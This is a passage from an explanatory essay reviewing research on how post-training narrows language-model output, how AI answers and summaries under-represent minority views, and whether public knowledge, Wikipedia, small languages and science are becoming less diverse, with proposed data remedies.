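Rewards are only one cause of narrowing, and in some models another cause is larger. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3, a model with seven billion parameters. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the original model's variety when it learned from example answers written by two other AI models, and another 4% in preference training. A version that answers directly, with examples from more sources, lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone kept 93%, although that training had no KL penalty and mostly rewarded success on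 tasks such as mathematics and coding, not answers that people liked.

In these models, imitation of other models' answers did more damage than rewards did.

The loss is easy to overlook because answers that are worded differently can make the same point. On average, the number of effectively different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of words and phrases stayed level or rose.

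Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one coding test and 83% on a test of following instructions. The reasoning version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA. Some of the answers missing on TruthfulQA were probably false, because it asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.

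### Do different models give the same answers?

If each chatbot left out different views, people could find more views by consulting several. Researchers have therefore measured variety within and across models.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) defines generative monoculture as model output that varies less than the human-written data for the same task. The researchers collected ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books, which the models had probably seen in training, and had five language models review the same books. The average human review of a book could fall anywhere on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), while the averages for the chat version of Llama 2 were mostly above 0.85. A student who asked that model about a controversial book would seldom see the case against it.

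Raising the temperature and telling the models to write as a particular person did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues discarded generated reviews that seemed incoherent, which may also have removed some unusual ones. They found that narrowing could be useful in programming, where the models produced a smaller range of solutions but favoured correct and efficient ones.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, extended the comparison to 25 models and 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot use. They drew 50 answers per request from each model and scored how similar each pair was in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page.

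The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

In September, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these measurements exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, so a high score does not prove that two answers share an idea. Some convergence remains, because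 pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* says the unrelated answers serve only as a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the newer models were about as repetitive as the older ones by this measure. Of 750 answers about time, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor and 13.6% a weaver, while more than 30 other images appeared less often. Much of this tail came from five models that often gave several metaphors in one answer. Among answers with a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was just 1.86.

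Nobody knows whether people would do better on this task. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so a model that favours it could be accurately reflecting human habits, and there is no human comparison group to test this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### Fewer arguments in public debates

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) compares AI answers with human ones on questions of public debate. It uses 195 debates from *The New York Times*, in which invited writers answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five leading models from different companies answered the same questions. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments were substantially the same. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample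 of pairs.

Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without anxiously pursuing sterility, as did two of the nine human writers. Others wrote about religious purification or how standards of hygiene differ between societies.

The study's design probably widens the gap between people and models. Kim and colleagues reduced each model's repeated answers to one representative argument, so an argument that a model made only occasionally might not count. Newspaper editors may also have picked writers because they disagreed, which would make the human group more varied than a random one. Still, the models' supporting reasons were also less varied than people's when the main argument was the same. In 16 debates where several people and all five models shared a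 main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

On yes-or-no questions, 34.5% of the models' essays opposed the proposal, compared with 43.1% of the human essays. The difference was larger for strong positions, which 63.4% of the models' essays took, compared with 76.1% of the human ones. A minority view can therefore also disappear when a model softens it into a compromise.

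Kim and colleagues also found a possible link to training. They used six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, to compare essays whose main argument appeared in other essays with essays whose main argument was unique. For essays written by people, the evaluators rated the shared argument higher in 59% to 75% of debates. Common arguments may be common because they are better, and the evaluator that focused on argument quality rated them higher in 62% of debates. But if developers use such scores as rewards, training can make common arguments appear much more often, even if the scores favour them only modestly.

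### Which topics gain and which disappear

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) counted topics in *Narrowing the Horizon* because a measure of variety does not show what is missing. For eight families of open models, they compared the original version with its post-trained versions. They asked the models for a solution to climate change in 64 wordings, typically requesting the best or most promising one in a single sentence, and collected 50 answers to each wording. They then sorted the keywords in the answers into 48 topics.

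Post-training made renewable energy much more prominent and reduced mentions of alternative economic systems, social and political change, and nuclear power. Peter and colleagues report that it multiplied the odds of renewable energy appearing in the larger models' answers by about 45. They describe this as almost 50 times more likely, but a ratio of odds can make the change in frequency sound larger than it is. If the original model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise that to 92%, or 4.6 times as often.

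The pattern does not fit a simple political bias. In answers to Peter and colleagues' questions about poverty and homelessness, post-training increased mentions of universal basic income and retraining for workers but reduced mentions of landlord reform and pension reform. The odds of mentioning landlord reform fell by a factor of about 22, a drop that would reduce a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%.

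The losses also depend on the model. The eight open families mentioned nuclear power less often after post-training, but Claude Haiku, Llama 4, GPT-5-Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it much more often than those families did. These four rarely mentioned alternative economic systems, and they promoted carbon pricing more than the open models did. Only Llama 4 has a public version from before post-training, so outsiders cannot tell how much post-training changed the other three.

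Some of the decline may occur because the post-trained models tended to write shorter, more technical answers, and a short sentence about the single best solution has little room for other ideas. The comparison also uses the original models as its baseline, whose answers reflect what people publish rather than what most people or most experts think. The study therefore shows which topics post-training made more or less common, but not how often each topic should appear.

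### Summaries of what people said

A narrow summary of a public consultation can do more direct harm than a narrow essay, because officials may read nothing else. If 1,000 people comment on a plan and the summary only has room for the five most common themes, it may leave out a concern that 40 people raised.

In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024), Yusen Zhang and colleagues tested how fairly nine language models summarized six collections of reviews, social media posts and transcripts. They judged a summary unfair if it gave any group's views less weight than the source did. Both the models' summaries and those written by people scored poorly, so returning to human summaries would not remove the problem.

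In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions and asked 4,500 people to judge AI summaries of those opinions. They used these judgements to train an automatic judge, then tested 18 language models. The models persistently under-represented minority positions.

Whether an AI answer includes minority viewpoints depends on what developers ask the system to do. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system for writing group statements, in a project with more than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom. A language model drafted several statements from a small group's written opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined those rankings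 to choose a statement, which it revised after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. The system had to win the approval of the people it was summarising, including the minority, whereas an ordinary request to summarise 1,000 comments doesn't include that requirement.

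Even a proportional summary could fail a public agency. If 900 people send the same letter in favour of a bridge and one engineer points out that the ground will not support it, the engineer's comment deserves more weight than its 0.1% share.

### Are the missing views hidden?

Post-training can make a minority view rare in a model's answers without anyone intending it, even though the model can still explain the view on request. Most of the omissions in these studies appear to be of this kind. Critics sometimes accuse AI companies of hiding minority views. The strongest evidence of this would be a model that leaves out a view even when a user asks for it by name.

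Being able to ask an AI about a minority viewpoint is little help to a reader who does not know the viewpoint exists. Someone who has never heard of landlord reform will ask how to reduce homelessness, read a fluent answer and have no reason to suspect that it left anything out. A listener is in the same position when a streaming service holds thousands of ghazals but never recommends one.

A reader can also recover many missing views by asking for a wide range without naming any, though this works least well for the rarest views. Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model then produced about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made. All five models together produced 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

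More varied essays did not always cover more of the human arguments. In Gemini's essays, 82% of the main arguments were unique, a higher share than in the human essays, but they covered only 55% of the distinct human arguments. Across the five models, between about 40% and 52% of the varied arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments. Some of these may be good new ideas, but the study did not assess this.

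Prompting for originality had a similarly limited effect in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues. The most effective prompts cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even when a reader asks for a minority view by name, a model may state it correctly but leave out the evidence that persuaded its supporters. Kim and colleagues gave language models a human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked for an essay from that writer's perspective. When the same model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique, less than half the human figure. People tended to cite particular cases, such as the flood defences that failed during Hurricane Sandy, while the models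 relied on general principles.

### Which views belong in an answer?

Leaving a view out is often right. Post-training is meant to remove false, abusive and dangerous answers, and Peter and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who simply maximised variety could bring those answers back. A short answer also has to leave out most of what people have said on a subject.

Whether leaving out a minority view is a mistake depends on the question. Suppose 10% of people in a country believe that vaccines cause autism. If a user asks what the public thinks, an answer that ignores the 10% is wrong. If the user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the answer should follow the evidence, and large studies have found no link. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to public opinion would give one user in ten a false answer.

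Proportions are more useful when the question is about preferences. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, but a model that always reports the majority's choice doesn't show the split.

Many political questions involve both evidence and preferences. Researchers can estimate how much a carbon tax would reduce emissions and who would pay, but neither their estimates nor the tax's popularity can determine how to weigh those costs against the benefits. On such questions, a reader may need the main arguments of each side, including a side with few supporters.

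*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent diverse views. It can present the range of reasonable views in one answer, adopt a particular perspective on request, or vary its answers to match the distribution of views in a population. If a model gives one view per answer in proportion to the population, and 10% of people hold a minority view, about nine out of ten users who ask once will not see that view. If the model instead describes both the majority and minority views and states how much support each has, every user sees the minority view.

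Wikipedia offers a possible rule for how much space a view should get. Its editors are supposed to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how many people hold them. This protects readers from false balance, where two sides get equal space despite very unequal evidence. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that just over half of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming. By then, most climate scientists agreed that human activity was contributing.

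Reliable sources have gaps, and experts can be wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before accepting in the 1960s that continents move. In 1930, a fair account of the evidence would have described the theory as a minority view with serious problems. An account that left it out would have kept readers from following the dispute.

Some of the omissions that researchers have found cannot be justified as excluding falsehoods. Landlord reform and nuclear power are policy options with informed supporters and opponents, so rarely mentioning them does not protect readers from an error. Peter and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which missing topics are valuable. With a list of the topics that post-training suppressed, people can at least debate each one on its merits.

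## Is public knowledge becoming less diverse?

Researchers have not shown that public knowledge as a whole is becoming less diverse. AI answers about well-known topics have generally become more varied since late 2022, though they still contain a narrower range of claims than ordinary search results. Wikipedia has lost readers, and research that uses AI covers a slightly narrower range of topics than other research. Predictions of knowledge collapse, a lasting narrowing of the knowledge people access and use, come from theoretical models and simulations whose assumptions are mostly untested.

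### Cheap answers from the middle

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, described how easy access to AI answers could narrow public knowledge even if every older source remained available. People may stop using an archive because they think it isn't worth visiting, and their successors may never learn that it holds anything useful.

Peterson simulated a community of 25 people over 100 rounds. In each round, each person can do research, get an answer more easily from an AI, or do neither. A bell-shaped curve represents everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. Research gives a random draw from the whole curve, while an AI answer comes from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre. The 100 most recent draws make up public knowledge.

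In the model, people earn a reward for moving public knowledge closer to the truth. If everyone neglects the tails, a draw from the tails earns more, so people have a reason to return to research. They learn this only gradually, from the rewards of earlier rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes that the public knowledge it inherits covers the full range of what can be known, and searches within that range.

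The table shows the Hellinger distance between public knowledge and the truth after nine generations. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The last column gives the share of a distribution whose removal would produce the same distance.

| Price of an AI answer | Distance from the truth | Equivalent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Same as research | 0.09 | 1.6% |
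| 20% cheaper | 0.22 | 9% |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 | 29% |

The result depends heavily on generational turnover. Without it, public knowledge loses part of its tails and then stabilizes. Peterson suggests that chains of AI systems could have the same effect as human generations, but faster. For example, someone might read an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. Public knowledge also stays closer to the truth when people learn more quickly what research is worth.

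The size of the effect also depends on the cut-off. The default AI never provides anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which on a normal bell curve is 45% of what there is to know. Peterson found little effect with a cut-off at two standard deviations, which removes about 5%.

Real models seem to make long-tail content rarer in their answers rather than remove it entirely. When Peterson repeatedly asked four models which philosophers had written about human well-being, the answers mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. Prompts that named a region, such as the Islamic world, produced a much more even mixture. The simulation therefore shows how a collapse could happen, but its distances do not estimate how much knowledge people will lose.

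### Less reason to learn

In Peterson's model, people can always gain by exploring what others neglect. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider what happens if AI advice is so good that people have little reason to learn at all.

A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds slightly to what the profession knows, but gains only from helping the patient. If an AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient may do just as well, but the profession learns less. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge, so in their model the AI's advice also loses value over time.

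In their model, X is the precision of a community's general knowledge, E is what its members' efforts add, and d measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. The next period's stock of knowledge is

1 ÷ (1/(X + E) + d)

When X is small, E must be about d × X² to keep X constant. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of X, because people gain less from studying their own case when they have little general knowledge to apply. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls by 1%.

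Suppose people put in just enough effort to maintain a small stock of knowledge, and a shock then cuts the stock to a quarter of its size. The reward for effort halves, and maintaining the new stock takes a sixteenth of the old effort. Knowledge then recovers if the elasticity of effort with respect to reward is below 4, and keeps shrinking if it is above that. With an elasticity of 2, for example, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than enough to maintain the new stock. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to 1/64, which is too little.

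In the model, sufficiently accurate AI eventually destroys all general knowledge above that line. Below it, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but a community can recover from a shock. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, people's long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of AI accuracy and declines beyond it.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate this elasticity. It could differ greatly between a profession with compulsory training and a hobby people can drop at any time. The paper also objects to the model's assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's part in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model where AI-generated data add to general knowledge, the collapsed state retains some general knowledge.

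The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Programmers who ask a chatbot leave no public answer for others to find. But some may have moved their discussions to company wikis or private chats, where the knowledge still exists but fewer people can reach it.

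Even if such a decline were proven, it would not show that knowledge had become less diverse. The model measures how much a community knows, and a community can know less about every subject without its knowledge becoming concentrated on fewer subjects.

### When an AI repeats its users' beliefs

Beliefs could also become less diverse if people mistake an echo of their own opinions for independent evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models users who each observe the world and also consult the same AI. The AI learns from the users' beliefs, but the users treat its answers as a separate source, so they count their own evidence again each time they consult it.

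Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. The group fails to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, lock-in happens when both weights are greater than 0.1. The users become increasingly confident in an estimate based largely on their early observations. The theorem does not establish how far that estimate is from the truth. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

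They then had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy read everyone's opinions and presented a summary as an expert view. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale. But they received no new evidence during the simulation, and copies of one model probably respond to an authority more uniformly than 100 people would.

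Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models held on a public website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and focused on those related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

They also looked for bends in the trend on the dates the website switched to a new model version, since gradual changes in its audience should not cause a sudden bend. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed downward, but only two results were statistically significant.

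Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because something else could have changed on the same dates. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect measure of belief, since a person who stops asking GPT-4 about religion may still hold the same religious views.

People can break such a loop if they check what they are told. Le describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues (2026) of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning about a changing world. The paradox persisted when people could also copy an AI that tracked the population's average, but disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

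### Have AI answers become narrower?

The largest direct test of whether public knowledge is becoming less diverse found the opposite. That study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), measured epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a body of text. The 2026 version covers 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It includes 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, marriage and K-pop, many of them people or events from 12 countries.

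The researchers used 200 requests for each topic, such as a request for an essay. The models answered each request twice, once from their training alone and once with paragraphs from web pages, a method called retrieval. Another language model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims. Software then grouped claims that implied each other, so two wordings of the same claim counted once. From these groups, the researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

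A fair comparison needs a larger sample from a varied source than from a repetitive one, because the varied source has more claims to find. If 3,000 of 10,000 sampled claims occur only once, about 30% of the source's further output will probably be claims the sample missed. Wright and colleagues estimated this share for each source and reduced the larger samples until they covered all the models equally well.

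Diversity increased from older to newer versions in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But every model was still less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the name of the topic.

| Source | Average effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Typical model, from training alone | 940 |
| Typical model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
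| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

The search results were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers, so GPT-5's answers were about 16% less varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison, describing GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because 40 pages were too few to cover the search results as thoroughly as the models' answers.

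These results count against a simple account of collapse, in which each new model is narrower than the last because the web contains more and more machine-written text. But what people read could still become less varied if they switch from search to chatbots, because GPT-5, though much more varied than earlier models, is less varied than Google. Peter and colleagues add that the topics people encounter most easily influence which issues they consider important, so a few widely used models could affect the political agenda.

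The size of this effect depends on how people use each source. Few people read 40 search results or ask a chatbot about the same topic in 200 ways. The study compares what a large population could encounter through each source, so it does not show whether one chatbot answer contains fewer claims than the one or two pages a person would otherwise have opened.

Larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, the effective number was about 219 higher for small models and 186 lower for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models repeat the same material because they memorise more. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, since the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. Without a check on accuracy, we can't tell how much of the small models' extra variety is useful.

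### Whose knowledge do the answers contain?

In Wright and colleagues' tests, which ran searches from the United States, retrieval increased variety most for general topics and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Countries with more varied search results generally gained more from retrieval. A chatbot connected to a search engine may therefore add little variety on countries that the search engine covers poorly.

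The researchers also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of the eight countries compared, the answers contained a wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones, and the reverse was not clearly true for any country. All the prompts were in English, so the models might have drawn more on local knowledge if asked in the local language. Still, an English-speaking reader is more likely to get English Wikipedia's version of another country's history.

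Every topic in the study had a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that this selection excludes very niche subjects, where rare knowledge is most likely to disappear. They found that answers about prominent topics became more varied, but a model could add detail about the Berlin Wall and still lose the little it once produced about a village festival.

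The benefit of retrieval also depends on who writes the pages. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that answers collapse when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself. Removing machine-written pages would help only partly, because a journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then write an article about its list. A detector would correctly identify the article as human writing, even though ChatGPT chose the films.

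### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Chatbots and people both get facts from Wikipedia, so a decline in its coverage would affect what people can learn from either Wikipedia or chatbots. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to the Pew Research Center, the foundation attributes the trend to generative AI and AI search summaries. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that the foundation noticed the decline only after discovering that a surge of visits from Brazil came from bots posing as people.

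AI summaries probably account for part of the fall. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that found Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Google disputes how the researchers measured these visits.

A fall in readership does not necessarily make reading less varied. Suppose popular articles get 90% of views and obscure ones get 10%. If AI summaries mostly answer simple questions about popular subjects, popular articles might lose 10% of their views and obscure ones only 2%. The obscure articles' share of views would then rise to 10.8%.

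The greater danger may be to editing. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. An article on a minor poet may depend on one volunteer, whereas hundreds of people watch the article on Shakespeare, so a loss of editors could harm obscure articles most. This is a forecast. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Lyu and colleagues that found less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute, but that decline does not show that obscure subjects suffered most. Researchers could test this by comparing edits to popular and obscure articles over several years and counting how many articles have lost their last active editor.

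### Small languages

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much they use its Wikipedia. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but the Pew Research Center reports that Hindi Wikipedia ranks 25th in all-time page views. Editions in much smaller languages may have only a few regular editors, so one person with a translation program can change a large part of an edition.

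Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that volunteers working on Wikipedias in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. He also reported that Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition, asked for it to be closed after finding that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it.

Machine translation can add articles to a small Wikipedia edition while reducing its usable knowledge. A translated article may contain invented words, and even a correct one usually repeats what the English edition covers instead of adding local knowledge. But outsiders damaged small editions before modern AI existed. In 2020, users discovered that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written or edited tens of thousands of articles in the Scots edition.

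A feedback loop could make the damage worse. For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few large sources of text online, so developers use it to train translation systems. If a system is trained on its predecessors' mistakes, it may produce more of them, and people may paste those into Wikipedia too. Judah's report documents the poor articles, but to measure how much they harm later systems, researchers would need to train the same system with and without them.

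### Rare forms within a language

A language can become less varied even if it loses no speakers. Vanmassenhove (2025) argues in *Losing our Tail, Again* that AI writing and translation could remove uncommon words and grammatical forms from languages as widely spoken as French.

Her main example comes from her earlier work with colleagues on machine translation. The English word "president" can become *président* for a man or *présidente* for a woman in French, but the systems chose the masculine form disproportionately often. When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on machine output, the feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared. Although the word is rare, French speakers need it to refer to a group of female presidents.

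The experiment shows what can happen to a translation system, but people can keep using a word that a machine has stopped producing. Vanmassenhove's article is a position paper and does not measure a decline in human French. She also cites an estimate, based on millions of digitised books, that the English vocabulary grew by more than 70% over fifty years. The growth predates modern chatbots, but it shows that a language can gain rare words even while technology standardises its spelling.

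AI has begun to influence which words people use. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite an estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also cite a study in which words typical of chatbots became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release. People can spread AI phrasing this way without anyone retraining a model. However, a rise in chatbot words such as "delve" does not establish that other words have disappeared. Researchers would have to count rare words as well to establish that.

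### The range of topics in science

Some of the best evidence that AI is associated with narrower work comes from science. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. They trained a language model to identify the papers that used AI methods, then compared these with the rest.

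Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower, and papers that cited the same AI study engaged with one another 22% less. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards established problems with plentiful data. For instance, AI can help a biologist find patterns in millions of protein sequences, but it is less useful for studying an organism that nobody has sequenced.

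The study covers decades of research and includes older machine-learning methods, so it provides little evidence about chatbots specifically. It is also observational, and scientists who work on data-rich problems are more likely to adopt AI, which could explain part of the difference. A narrower range of topics among AI papers does not prove that science as a whole has narrowed, since other scientists may still work on the neglected topics. The risk would grow if funders and universities rewarded the extra papers and citations, because young researchers would have less reason to choose subjects that AI cannot yet help with.

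### Does AI make people's ideas more alike?

Experiments with individual people have had mixed results. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some wrote without help, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and less creative writers gained the most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, but the stories written with its ideas were also more similar to one another.

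Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, however, found that showing people many ideas from ChatGPT made their collective ideas more diverse. In their experiment, more than 800 people from over 40 countries thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both. Their ideas then became examples for later participants, so the researchers could follow how the collection of ideas evolved. When participants saw many AI examples, the collection's diversity also grew faster, but individual ideas were no more creative. A small number of AI examples had no clear effect.

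The experiments used different tasks and measures, but their results need not conflict. The effect on diversity depends on how the AI's suggestions compare with what people would have thought of otherwise. If ten writers have ten different ideas and six of them replace their own with the same AI suggestion, the effective number of ideas falls from 10 to 3.4. If ten people are split evenly between two obvious ideas and two from each side switch to a new one from the AI, the effective number rises from 2 to almost 3.

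The type of model may also matter. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that people's argumentative essays became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT, which had gone through post-training, but not when they wrote with the original GPT-3. This fits the evidence that post-training makes a model's own answers less varied.

People may also lose different things when they accept an AI's suggestions. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Two Indian writers could then write about entirely different subjects and still both lose local ways of describing them.

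Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and the participants went back to their usual books, friends and teachers afterwards. A year-long experiment could give some schools or writing groups regular access to the same AI, others access to several different ones, and a third set no access. If the ideas of the groups with one AI grew more alike, even in work they did without it, that would be much stronger evidence that AI narrows what people think of for themselves.

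## What keeps minority content in circulation?

Minority content stays in circulation if human examples of it remain in the training data and people get a chance to see it. No single remedy does both. An archive of human text can restore a view that models can no longer produce, but it won't help a song that a recommender never shows. If a model can produce a view but rarely does, two methods can help without new training. A user can ask for several answers at once, as in verbalized sampling, or the model can search the web before answering.

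### Dated archives

A document that existed before ChatGPT is unlikely to have been written by a chatbot. If developers include such documents in every training round, the training data will always contain some examples of each rare view in the archive. In experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, keeping a tenth of the original text limited the damage, though the rarest views need far more.

Archives are cheap to store, but they go out of date. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in more than 40 languages, because AI-generated text had polluted the web pages it relied on. The database describes language as of 2021, so any word coined since then is missing.

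Text that predates ChatGPT also isn't guaranteed to be good human writing, especially in smaller languages. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 Kazakh passages that provably predate ChatGPT. After several rounds of automatic cleaning, Ozaman, a native speaker, read a random sample of 52 and judged only 33 valid. Twelve were broken or cut short, five read like machine translation, and two were boilerplate or partly Russian. Educational websites had the lowest share of valid passages, at six of 13. Developers can pay native speakers to read a few dozen passages from each source to find out which sources should get less weight.

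### Surprising documents

Gambetta and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't require knowing who wrote a document. In each round, the current model scores every document in the pool by perplexity, and the 1,000 most surprising become the next training set. After ten rounds with Llama 2, the model's wording was about as varied as when it trained on randomly chosen human documents. It was also slightly better at picking plausible endings for sentences and less likely to put nearly all its probability on a single next token.

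The makeup of the pool helps explain this success. It always contained 15,000 human documents, while each round added only 1,000 generated ones, and nearly all the documents the filter chose were human. The method therefore finds human text in a mixed pool, and it can't create rare content where none remains.

The filter also takes a lot of compute, because each new model has to process the whole pool before training starts. Surprising wording is a poor guide to unusual ideas. A rare opinion in plain words may score low on perplexity, while random characters score very high. Gambetta and colleagues suggest an upper limit on perplexity to exclude noise, but a limit suited to standard English could also exclude dialects and small languages that the model predicts badly.

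### Detectors and the writers they misjudge

Developers can run a detector over every page and discard those that look machine-made. In 2025, George Drayson and colleagues tested a gentler version when retraining small language models. They used detector scores to sample likely human text more often, which prevented the collapse they saw without this sampling. The danger for minority content is that a detector may mistake human writing for machine writing more often for some groups than for others.

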